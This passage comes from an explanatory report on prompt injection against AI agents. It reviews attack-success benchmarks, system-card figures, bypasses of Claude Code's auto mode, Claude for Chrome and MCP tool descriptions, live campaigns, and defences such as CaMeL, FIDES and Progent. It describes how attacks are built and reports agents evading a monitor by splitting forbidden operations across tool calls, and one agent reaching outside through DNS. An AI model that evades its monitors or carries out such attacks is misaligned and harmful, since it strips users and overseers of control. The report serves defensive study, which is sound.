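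That is a small burden, but the test conditions favored the rules. The researchers wrote the seven rules for this benchmark's wallet, firewall, private information and email, and did not let an attacker adapt to them. They also counted a call held for approval as a stopped attack, which assumes that the person asked will refuse it. Many tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside the rules, so an office with more to protect would see more interruptions. Zhao and colleagues do not claim general protection, but their result shows that rules written for a few sensitive resources can stop attacks that a fairly recent model follows a quarter of the time.

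### The same request in other words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) examined how much an attack's success depends on its wording. They gave an agent an invented secret and told it to send the secret to only one trusted address. The agent received a web page to summarise and could either finish or send data somewhere. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret when given the tampered page but not when given a clean version.

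Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which leaked nothing in 200 trials. Those trials alone would have put the upper bound on its leak rate at about 2%. The researchers then presented the same leak as a routine part of the task, in seven further wordings. Two of these worked in all 20 trials, while two others never worked. One wording that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on its smaller version, GPT-4o mini.

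Small changes in wording also affected success rates. The researchers rewrote one of the two most successful attacks five times without changing its idea, and the success rate ranged from 0 to 100%, with an average of 52%. They calculate that an attacker who tried three of these versions would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. These figures cover only one strong attack and five paraphrases of it, so they don't show how often attackers succeed in general. When the researchers wrote 13 pages based on new ideas, the attacks failed in all 130 trials. An attacker who has a page that works can apparently vary it easily, but finding one by hand may take some effort.

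The instructions meant to protect the secret were just as sensitive to wording. Removing the confidentiality order raised the success rate of the reworded attacks only from 32% to 38%, which is within the normal variation between runs. When the researchers added a broad ban on passing on the secret "in any form", none of 120 attacks succeeded. When they kept a list of forbidden behaviours but dropped those three words, the rate rose to 49%. A developer who relies on such an instruction has no good way to know which version works until someone attacks it.

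A separate model that only had to detect attacks did much better. The model, GPT-4o mini, flagged all 80 reworded pages and none of the clean ones, although it often followed the injected instructions in the same pages when it was the agent. The detector was told what to look for, so the 100% detection rate is a best case for this kind of detector. The result still supports using an injection scanner as well as a well-trained model, since a model working on a task can miss an attack that another model would detect.

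These results are for old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four others were small open models. Rewording the attacks greatly raised the success rate on five of the six, so the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but the study doesn't show that it is as large in a model from late 2026. It does show that when every attack in a test fails, the model may still be vulnerable to the same attacks worded differently. Trajectory Labs' optimised attacks were surely harder to resist than the openly worded ones that GPT-4o ignored, but their 72 scenarios still cover only a small part of the possible wordings.

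Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, and the secret stayed out of its replies in all 48 valid trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.4%. They also connected no tool through which ChatGPT could have sent the secret away, so they tested only whether a page could change its answer, not whether a page could make it execute a tool call. The product may have used a different model, a filter on web pages or stricter instructions, and an outsider can't tell which. A buyer can therefore infer little about a product from a test of the model it contains, whether the result is good or bad.

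### What the companies' system cards measure

AI companies release each major model with a system card, a document that describes tests of the model's abilities and risks. System cards include some of the largest prompt-injection tests, and companies have results for new models before anyone outside can test them. The cards seldom describe a product's default protections.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI updated its card for GPT-5.6 on 3 August. It generated attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses in other models. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 3.77% of the time. The second rate is about 75 times the first, so a company that quoted only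 the first would greatly understate its agent's exposure to hidden attacks. OpenAI's 3.77% is roughly similar to the 5.83% that Trajectory Labs found for Sol with Auto-review. This makes the Trajectory Labs result harder to dismiss because a competitor commissioned the test, though the two tests differ too much for a closer comparison.

Anthropic's system cards report results separately for different kinds of tasks. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For adaptive attacks in coding, Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

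| Model | Test | Attack success rate | What was tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | Model | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based work, one attempt | 17.8% | Model | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based work, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | Model | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen-based work, within 200 attempts | 57.1% | Model with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
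| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Model or setup not specified | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Model or setup not specified | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks in material the agent reads | 3.77% | Model in OpenAI's test environments | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Attacks in material the agent reads | 3.32% | Model in OpenAI's test environments | TechRepublic |
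| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attacks in material the agent reads | 2.94% | Model in OpenAI's test environments | TechRepublic |

The screen-based results for Opus 4.6 are the most worrying in the table. Without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% within 200 attempts. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was still 57.1%. An agent that clicks through websites can be far easier to hijack than one that edits code, even if both use the same model.

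Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but has a worse figure for coding. A change in the attacks is at least as likely an explanation as a weaker model, so figures from different cards can't safely be compared without checking that the test stayed the same. Comparisons within one card are more reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. It also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. That benchmark grew out of a public contest with 1.8 million submissions, according to Zhao and colleagues, and most of it is private, so developers can't easily train on it.

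None of these figures covers the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, and its card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). People who use Fable 5.2 can start with that section and look for figures given with and without safeguards and after many attempts. The rates above can't replace test results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, cautions in its alignment section that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and this applies equally to injection tests.

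### Is this good enough for a default?

Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison, in an interview before the Trajectory Labs results came out, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" and that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. The tests support her view that the problem is nearly solved in practice. Recent Claude models resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks before any check intervened. The realistic alternative to auto mode is a person who approves most of the dangerous commands, so an imperfect default can still be an improvement.

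The opposing argument is that agents may always remain susceptible, however well they do in tests. One reason is that models receive instructions and data in one stream. A stronger reason is that people want agents to follow some of the instructions they read. A developer who asks an agent to get a project running expects it to follow the project's setup instructions, and in Willison's example of a malicious package, an attacker exploits this. The planted text doesn't contradict the user's request, so training a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the request won't help. The agent would have to know that the package is malicious, and the text may contain no sign of that. The same is true of the false address for the bookkeeper's accountant.

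This argument seems right, and it means that no test result will justify assuming the model will stop every attack. It doesn't show that attacks will succeed often, however. Spam filters and locks also fail sometimes, and people sensibly rely on them when a failure does little harm. The harder question is how much harm one failure can do, and how many people it would affect at once.

A default affects many people. If an attacker sent a tampered invoice to 10,000 firms and all their agents read it, about nine agents would do what the attacker wanted, at the 0.09% rate that Trajectory Labs measured for Claude models without permission checks. Each firm could reasonably consider that a small risk, but their results would not be independent, because they would be running the same model with the same safeguards on the same text. Most tampered invoices would probably fool almost none of the agents,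 while an occasional one might fool thousands. An average rate doesn't show this variation, and attackers can reuse the wordings that work.

The evidence is good enough to justify using a recent Claude model in auto mode, with its default settings, for programming in a folder with backups and no valuable secrets, but not for an agent that reads strangers' documents, can open the customer list and can email anyone, because a single successful attack there can't be undone. The evidence also doesn't carry over to other products just because they also have a capable model and some kind of check, since OpenClaw used Claude Opus 4.6 and still obeyed every stranger in a group chat.

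Anthropic claims less than Wu's remark suggests. It says auto mode reduces risk for most users but can't eliminate it, because the mode relies on classifiers. Willison had predicted a disaster involving coding agents in 2026 and would like to be wrong. In response to the zero, he resolved to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

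## Reported bypasses and the safeguards that failed

On 26 August 2026, twelve days after auto mode became Claude Code's default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got past it in most of a small number of attempts. Trajectory Labs had made 720 attempts against the same mode and model, and none succeeded. Researchers have reported many other bypasses since 2025. Most are demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts and machines, so they show which safeguards can fail, but not how often criminals get past them.

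### Content trusted because of where it came from

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits found that an MCP server could influence an agent before the agent had used any of the server's tools. MCP's safety principles call for the user's consent before a tool runs, but the application adds the tool's description to the prompt as soon as the server connects. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* describes how applications including Claude Desktop followed instructions in a hostile description while working with other tools. The hostile tool was never called, so it would not have triggered an approval prompt. The user might still have been asked to approve the command that the instructions altered, but Trail of Bits considers that weak protection because people often ask an assistant for help with commands they don't know well.

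Researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai later used the same weakness to take over the user's computer. 凤凰网's *Claude Code被轻易攻破，仅需一个假工具* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes their study, which the software-testing conference ISSTA accepted for 2026. They attacked six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. In older versions of all six, a malicious tool led the agent to run the attacker's command while also doing the harmless task the user had requested. In Claude Code, the attack also got past a smaller model that served as a guard.

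The researchers first extracted each product's standing instructions, then wrote the malicious tool's text to match them. Their extraction method recovered the most complete text in 18 of 25 agent-model combinations, although the same models reliably refuse to reveal such instructions in chat. That the imitation worked fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models identify a speaker largely by style. This tailoring may also explain why Huang and colleagues, who did not report doing it, rated Claude Code 2.0.25 safe from a malicious tool that tried to make it run a script.

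Websites now publish guidance for agents, often in a file called llms.txt that describes a software product and how to install it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the security firm Pandex checked 8,565 of these files. It found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misnamed or out of date, as well as some web addresses that anyone could claim. Pandex published test programs that reported back when run. The first report arrived after four minutes, and agents at Fortune 500 companies were among those that ran the code.

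At most 2.8% of the files contained a bad reference, but every agent that consults such a file can make the same mistake. The speed of the first report is weaker evidence, because automated security scanners also download and run newly published packages. The agents belonged to different companies, so the result doesn't describe any one product's default. The case is troubling because the website's owner had written the instructions in good faith, and they didn't conflict with what the user presumably wanted.

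Project instruction files carry even more authority, because an agent treats them as instructions for the whole project. Fadilpašić (2026) warned in October, in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, that agents will read anything in AGENTS.md, a common name for such a file. In Claude Code, a hostile CLAUDE.md could influence both the agent and the classifier that checks the agent.

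Ordinary software can also trust content because of its location. Anthropic's browser extension for Chrome had this flaw in every version before 1.0.41, according to BeyondMachines. One of Anthropic's web addresses hosted an outside supplier's component with a known weakness. The supplier had updated the component but left old copies online. An attacker who used one could obtain access tokens for the victim's Gmail and Google Drive, read the victim's conversations with the model and send email as the victim. Making the model more resistant to planted text would not have fixed the flaw. Anthropic released the fixed version in January 2026.

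### Steps that each looked acceptable

In the August test, Rehberger, who publishes as wunderwuzzi, asked Claude Code to summarise a website, using Claude Opus 5 in auto mode (wunderwuzzi, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The site led the agent to take an ordinary-looking step of its own that ran the attacker's code. The code ran with the user's access to the computer, so a backup of the project folder would not have protected login keys or files outside that folder. The sandbox was off by default.

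Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind the reported success rate of 60 to 80%. The main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. A second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 95% for three successes in five runs and 28% to over 99% for four, so the true rate could be well below 60%. Even 15% would be a serious failure rate for an attack that can start with a request to summarise a page.

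This result is consistent with Trajectory Labs' finding of zero successful attacks, because its 72 scenarios did not include this attack. Running each scenario ten times could not reveal a weakness that none of them tested. If one in every hundred possible scenarios contained an attack that usually worked, a random selection of 72 would miss all of them nearly half the time (0.99^72 ≈ 0.48). Attackers also don't choose scenarios at random. Rehberger set out to test the zero result with an attack aimed at this product, and needed only one that worked.

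The attack also differed from those in the fixed set, where agents encountered planted instructions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with a reader who pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the site, and prefers to call the attack a "confused environment attack". An injection scanner would therefore have had no planted instruction to detect.

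The classifier receives the session's earlier tool calls but not their results. Crosley's criticism that it judges actions one at a time, when the danger came from the combination of several harmless ones, is therefore slightly unfair. Withholding the results protects the classifier from manipulation, but it probably also hid the evidence the classifier needed, since the warning signs in this case were mostly in what the agent had downloaded.

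In a few runs, Claude noticed that something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode's classifier blocked the attempt, leaving the computer less safe than if it had allowed the command. Without the agent's reason for running it, a command that kills a running program can be misclassified as destructive. Willison stresses this failure, which affects anyone who counts on the agent to recover by itself.

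Agents can split a forbidden action into acceptable parts even without an attacker. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a September 2026 benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues with 50 tasks that each require something a monitor forbids. The agents knew about the monitor, and nobody asked them to evade it. With three attempts per task, agents tried to get around the monitor in up to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and succeeded in up to 88%, sometimes by dividing an operation among several tool calls. The monitor was not Claude Code's, but the results suggest that checking single actions is a weak defense against an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task.

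Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026 a hostile website led Claude, in Anthropic's chat product, to reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the pages it requested. A site's owner can always see which pages are requested, so an agent that can only read the web can still send information out. A product that allows every page request because reading changes nothing would not prevent this kind of leak.

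### Actions before or outside a check

Another July report concerned Claude for Chrome, which can work in a user's logged-in accounts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found the extension did not check whether the click that started a task came from the user. Another extension could therefore start any of nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The attack required a malicious extension in the victim's browser with permission to run code on Claude's website.

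Claude for Chrome asks before acting by default, so the forged task still produced an approval box that the user had to click (The Hacker News, 2026). In the optional mode that acts without asking, the task ran silently, and Manifold raised its severity rating from high to critical. The default did help, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns that a victim may see only a normal-looking interaction or a brief prompt. Someone who often uses Claude to read email could easily approve the forged request without wondering who made it. Manifold published no figures on how many people would do so.

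Constantin counts this among four disclosures in about ten days that July, each from a different research team. Another involved poisoned memory. Constantin attributes all four to giving a model an inbox, a calendar, a memory and the power to act. That explains why the attacks matter more than a chatbot's wrong answers, but it is less helpful for choosing a safeguard. The Chrome flaw needs a check on who started the task, while poisoned memory needs a limit on what the agent can save and later rely on.

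Deny rules, which forbid certain commands, are one of Claude Code's firmest controls. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that the program silently skipped these rules on very long commands after Anthropic changed the check to save processing costs. According to VPNCentral's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains*, Claude Code could show a general approval prompt for a command the user expected it to refuse. VPNCentral considers a malicious project instruction file the most likely way for an attacker to exploit this.

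Adversa, which sells AI security services, refers in its headline to more than 500,000 developers, an estimate of how many were exposed, not how many were attacked. Still, the flaw was serious, because people write deny rules so they don't have to catch the same dangerous command again at a prompt. A user who tested a rule on a short command would have seen it work. Anthropic lists a fix in version 2.1.90, but copies installed through the package managers Homebrew or WinGet do not update themselves.

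In December 2025, the security researcher Ari Marzouk disclosed more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools under the name IDEsaster. Every tool that Marzouk tested was vulnerable, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 24 of the flaws received CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws. Attackers could use the flaws to steal data or run their own code on developers' computers. The attacks used an agent's permitted actions to trigger older features of the code editor, which the approval checks on the agent did not cover. These features act automatically because their designers expected only the developer to control them.

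These flaws affected many products and versions, so a buyer has to check each product's security advisories to find out which fixes it has. Claude Code's review of edits to settings and startup files and the write limits in OpenAI's Windows sandbox address this kind of attack.

Network limits have had gaps too. Until version 2.1.257, Claude Code's sandbox could fail to block a forbidden address written in an unusual form, according to Crosley. Crosley also describes an OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot in September through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. No attacker was involved, but planted text could direct an agent to use the same route. A monitor raised an alert about twelve minutes after the contact. OpenAI then added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the contact.

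### Attacks seen in use

Criminals have begun planting instructions for AI agents on live websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up in search results and put instructions in parts of the page that people don't see. One site posed as documentation for a software library and directed coding agents to pay $3 for a worthless licence. The other impersonated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make agents treat the fake site as the real one.

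Zscaler then tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model made this mistake.

The campaigns are good evidence that attackers consider agents worth targeting, but not that the attacks make money, because Mascellino reports no victims. Zscaler tested the models in an agent it had built and equipped to make payments, so the results don't show what a product with an approval prompt would have done. A bookkeeper whose agent can't make payments could not lose money directly to the first campaign. The second is more relevant to that bookkeeper, because an agent that trusts a false site can pass on false information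 without calling any harmful tool.

Pandex also found one case in which someone had used a website's guidance for agents to spread real malware. With Zscaler's two campaigns, that makes three attacks in actual use and many more demonstrations. The count probably understates the number of attempts, because a site owner or user may never notice hidden text that fails. Not every demonstration is a sign of current crime. Rehberger's site, for example, served its test content only to approved addresses, so it could not have harmed anyone who came across it.

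### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

Vendors fixed some of these problems promptly and disputed others. The table lists the default and the latest known response for each case involving a specific Anthropic product.

| Case | Default in force | Anthropic's response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5, code execution, August 2026 | Auto mode on, sandbox off, on Pro, Max and Team plans | Closed the report as "Informative" | No specific fix; later versions approve less automatically |
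| Claude for Chrome, forged tasks, July 2026 | Asks before acting | Limited the tasks in May; closed the reports as resolved | Still open in version 1.0.80, current in July |
| Claude chat, leak of personal details, July 2026 | Not checked | Paid no bounty | Not checked |
| Claude Code, skipped deny rules, April 2026 | A person approved most commands | Fixed the check | Fixed in version 2.1.90 |
| Claude's Chrome extension, flaw in a supplier's component | Not checked | Released a new version | Fixed in version 1.0.41 |

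The first case is the most sharply disputed. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the product was working as designed. According to Crosley, Anthropic regards auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier that is not expected to catch a determined attack made of harmless-looking steps. Crosley says Anthropic considers the real security boundary to be operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing connections.

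Classifying a report this way is reasonable because a vulnerability is normally a failure of a guaranteed protection that a developer can repair, such as a deny rule that doesn't block what it should. A classifier makes mistakes even when it works as intended, and a patch for one attack would leave countless others. Crosley considers Anthropic's answer more honest than a stronger claim, because developers would rely on a guarantee that no classifier can meet.

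wunderwuzzi replies that Anthropic's messages conflict. The company had publicised a success rate of 0.00% for attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode, and Boris Cherny of Anthropic had posted that layered defences could bring the rate for unseen attacks to approximately zero. When the August announcement appeared, a colleague suggested on Twitter that its title should have been "defeating the lethal trifecta", as Willison reports. The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Anthropic's October update to the announcement also tells users that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked", which sounds like more than a best effort.

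Anthropic is right about the limits of a classifier, but the default may still be inadequate. Anthropic considers the sandbox a security boundary and the classifier not to be one, yet users who accept the defaults get the classifier without the sandbox.

Anthropic tightened auto mode soon afterwards. Version 2.1.257, from 1 September, stopped automatically approving certain attempts to obtain cloud credentials, evade network limits or reach other customers' systems, unless the user's settings mark them as expected. The next day, version 2.1.259 added an option for unattended runs that denies any call that would otherwise need a person's approval. Crosley points out that Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either version would stop Rehberger's attack. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a later version.

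In May, Anthropic responded to an earlier flaw in Claude for Chrome, called ClaudeBleed, by limiting outside requests to a fixed set of tasks. Manifold's researchers argue that this fix was incomplete because it did not change which extensions could send requests. They found the bypass still working eight releases later, although Anthropic had closed both of their reports as resolved.

Manifold has the better case because Claude for Chrome gave the attacker new access. An extension with access only to Claude's website could not normally read the victim's Gmail, but through Claude for Chrome it could. Ordinary software can fix this by verifying that a click came from the user. A vendor can still fairly argue that someone who has installed a malicious extension is already in trouble. For the same reason, many companies exclude attacks that begin with a malicious MCP server from their threat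 model, the list of attacks that a product is meant to withstand.

Relying on isolation as the real boundary also has limits. Crosley cites an essay by the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that sandboxes are only a small part of the solution once an agent needs outside information to be useful. Something still has to check what passes through the permitted connection, and often that is another model. The September DNS contact supports putting the block in ordinary software where possible, but the bookkeeper's agent will still have to receive invoices from outside.

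How a vendor classifies a report also affects what users learn. A fixed vulnerability has a version number that an administrator can check the firm's computers against. Rehberger's report has none, so an administrator who installs every security update promptly could still be running the default it describes.

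## Strengthening a default that falls short

When no fix is available, an administrator can still limit what an agent reads, what it can access and what it can do. These limits often protect more than a better classifier would, because they still apply after injected text has misled the model.

### Three facts and four steps

Before changing any settings, write down three facts about the agent as it is actually set up:

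- Whether it reads untrusted material. Email, web pages and outside documents count, and so do the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply.
- What private data and sensitive systems it can reach. Count everything its tools and credentials open, not just what the task needs.
- What it can change or send. Fetching a web page counts as sending.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision by a person or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam message tells an email agent to forward the user's inbox. The owner can prevent the theft by letting the agent read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping real data away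 from it, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The rule is a good first test, but it's coarse. A trusted sender can forward a hostile invoice without noticing, and an agent that holds no secrets can still wipe a shared folder it has write access to. Meta also cautions that an agent can satisfy the rule and still give its user false information.

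If the agent has all three properties, make changes in this order:

1. Remove a capability. Disconnect the mailbox, delete the tool that runs commands, or take away a credential. An attacker can't misuse a tool that isn't there, and nobody has to write a rule for it. Sometimes it is enough to split the task. Meta describes an agent that researches on the web and then permanently loses its outside communication before it opens internal data.

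2. Confine the agent. A sandbox or a separate container also limits actions that nobody thought to forbid.

3. Authorize individual actions. Software outside the model checks the recipient, amount or file in each call. Speed is no obstacle, since the authorization system that Dantuluri and Sundi built took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. In their simulation, a hijacked subagent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held the main agent's credentials. The simulated tasks were very narrow, so a real agent would keep more access than that.

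4. Ask a person about the rare actions that are hard to reverse. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically so that people still read the requests they get. Changes to the agent's own tools, credentials or network limits also belong here, because they affect every later session.

The later steps come last because they depend on more things going right. Whoever writes a rule has to anticipate the case, and a reviewer has to pay attention.

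Users of a finished product can do much of this in its settings. In Claude Code, the bookkeeper could disconnect the mailbox, turn on the sandbox, and block both sandboxed commands and the built-in file tools from accessing the customer list. Codex already has its sandbox on, so its connectors are the first thing to check.

For the third step, researchers have designed several systems that go well beyond a list of permitted recipients. Four of them show what stronger enforcement can guarantee and how much useful work it can prevent.

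### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside content. One model turns the user's request into a program of tool calls, which an interpreter runs. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts the values the program needs. Each value carries a record of its source and who may read it, and ordinary software checks this record before passing the value to a tool.

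If the bookkeeper asks the agent to email the accountant a summary of an invoice, the program sends one email, and text in the PDF can't add a second. But *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that an attack on this kind of agent can also succeed by corrupting a value that the plan uses. The planted text could still put a false account number in the summary.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Its developers demonstrated side channels, in which the agent's observable behaviour reveals private data that the agent never sends directly.

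AgentDojo suits CaMeL unusually well, so the modest loss of seven percentage points may understate the loss on other tasks. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. Each task also contains a helpful instruction from a third party, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

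Ma and colleagues report that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model, even without an attack. *ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that CaMeL completed none under attack, while an undefended agent completed 35%. Wang, Gu and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, but their result agrees with Ma and colleagues'. The setup may explain part of the failure, since Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tasks. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks.

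*Twin Agent* (2026) cites software engineering as an example of work that suits such designs poorly, because the agent has to keep revising its approach as it learns more. That may help explain why, according to McKerchar, none of the mainstream agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub's Copilot agent and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL by May 2026.

### FIDES: labels that follow information

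FIDES, the design behind the trust labels in Microsoft's Agent Framework, lets the agent plan as it goes but tracks which data has influenced it. It gives each piece of data one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Anything made from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex and Priya may read one email, and Alex and Marco may read another. After reading both, the agent can automatically send its next message only to Alex.

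Before each tool call, a policy engine compares the labels with that tool's rules. FIDES stores untrusted results in named variables and gives the main model only the names, so that rules against untrusted text don't stop all work. The main model can call a second model, which has no tools, to read a variable. It can also limit the reply to yes or no, or to a choice from a list, which leaves little room for an instruction.

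Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without rules, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent, but with rules none succeeded against it or FIDES, so the security came from the rules. The variables were meant to recover some of the work that the rules would otherwise block. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
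|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did better than the basic agent with rules in every area except travel, where the rules blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the travel figure to 68%. The banking figure is lower partly by design, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file. FIDES is meant to block actions like paying a bill according to the instructions in the bill. A firm that wants this done automatically needs some other way to confirm the payment details.

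The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what it writes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile email could make the second model return an empty summary. A stricter rule could require every value in a call to be trustworthy, but then the agent could never email a summary of an outside document.

Of the four, FIDES has come closest to adoption. Microsoft says that when a developer turns on Agent Framework's experimental labels, the framework hides untrusted results from the main model by default. GitHub Copilot CLI also has experimental support for FIDES, but users have to turn it on, and it covers only selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server.

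That server can label content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. The trusted label would be wrong if an employee had copied an outsider's file into a private repository.

### Progent: rules for each task

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules about tools and the values passed to them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. A conventional program then compares the old and new rules. A revision that permits nothing new takes effect at once, but someone has to approve any revision that permits more.

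Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, without reducing the share of tasks completed, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. These tests approved every extension automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and each extension on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, but a busy office worker may review these requests less carefully than an experiment participant.

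Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with a small open model and an attack adapted to Progent. The ordinary attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adapted attack 2.6%. The test included only one type of adapted attack, so the result is encouraging but not decisive.

Progent's guarantee has a gap that matters for the bookkeeper. Suppose the initial rules let the agent email any address, and a later revision limits it to the accountant's address. If the agent took that address from the supplier's PDF, the address could be the attacker's, and Progent would accept the revision automatically because the new rules permit less than the old ones. The firm can close the gap by taking addresses only from its own contact list.

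*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's written answers, and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules. These rules get harder to write as the number of tools grows. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, where an agent has 33 tools on average, Progent lost much of its usefulness.

Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands. Developers can evidently add it to existing agents, but the researchers, not the companies or projects behind those products, built the integrations.

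### Masking parts of a web page

Web agents are harder to protect this way because a single page mixes the site's own buttons with strangers' comments. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the parts written by strangers with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page. If the agent needs information about a hidden comment, it queries a separate model, which can return only yes or no, a number, a date or an item from a list, so a planted command can't reach the agent through the answer.

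In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, masking preserved the share of tasks completed on ten purpose-built websites but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much as running without it. On a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code, the agents completed most tasks. They failed when they needed the actual wording of something, such as a user's feature request. When the second model could return text that a user had approved, the agents did as well as without masking. No attack succeeded in a separate test with strengthened injections.

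The second model can still return a false answer in the right format. If the agent has to choose one item from several that strangers wrote, an attacker can get it to choose the wrong one and then act on it. The guarantee also depends on the site's owner being honest and every untrusted part being labelled correctly. When a language model labelled the parts from the page's structure, it missed nothing on Reddit but missed 8.5% of the groups compared on GitLab. The agent would read any text in those missed groups directly.

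Masking is a research prototype with public code. The most similar design in a mainstream product that Nikolić and colleagues describe is Google Chrome's agent security, which hides embedded content that comes from sites unrelated to the user's task and uses a model isolated from web content to check each action.

### Weaknesses in added defences

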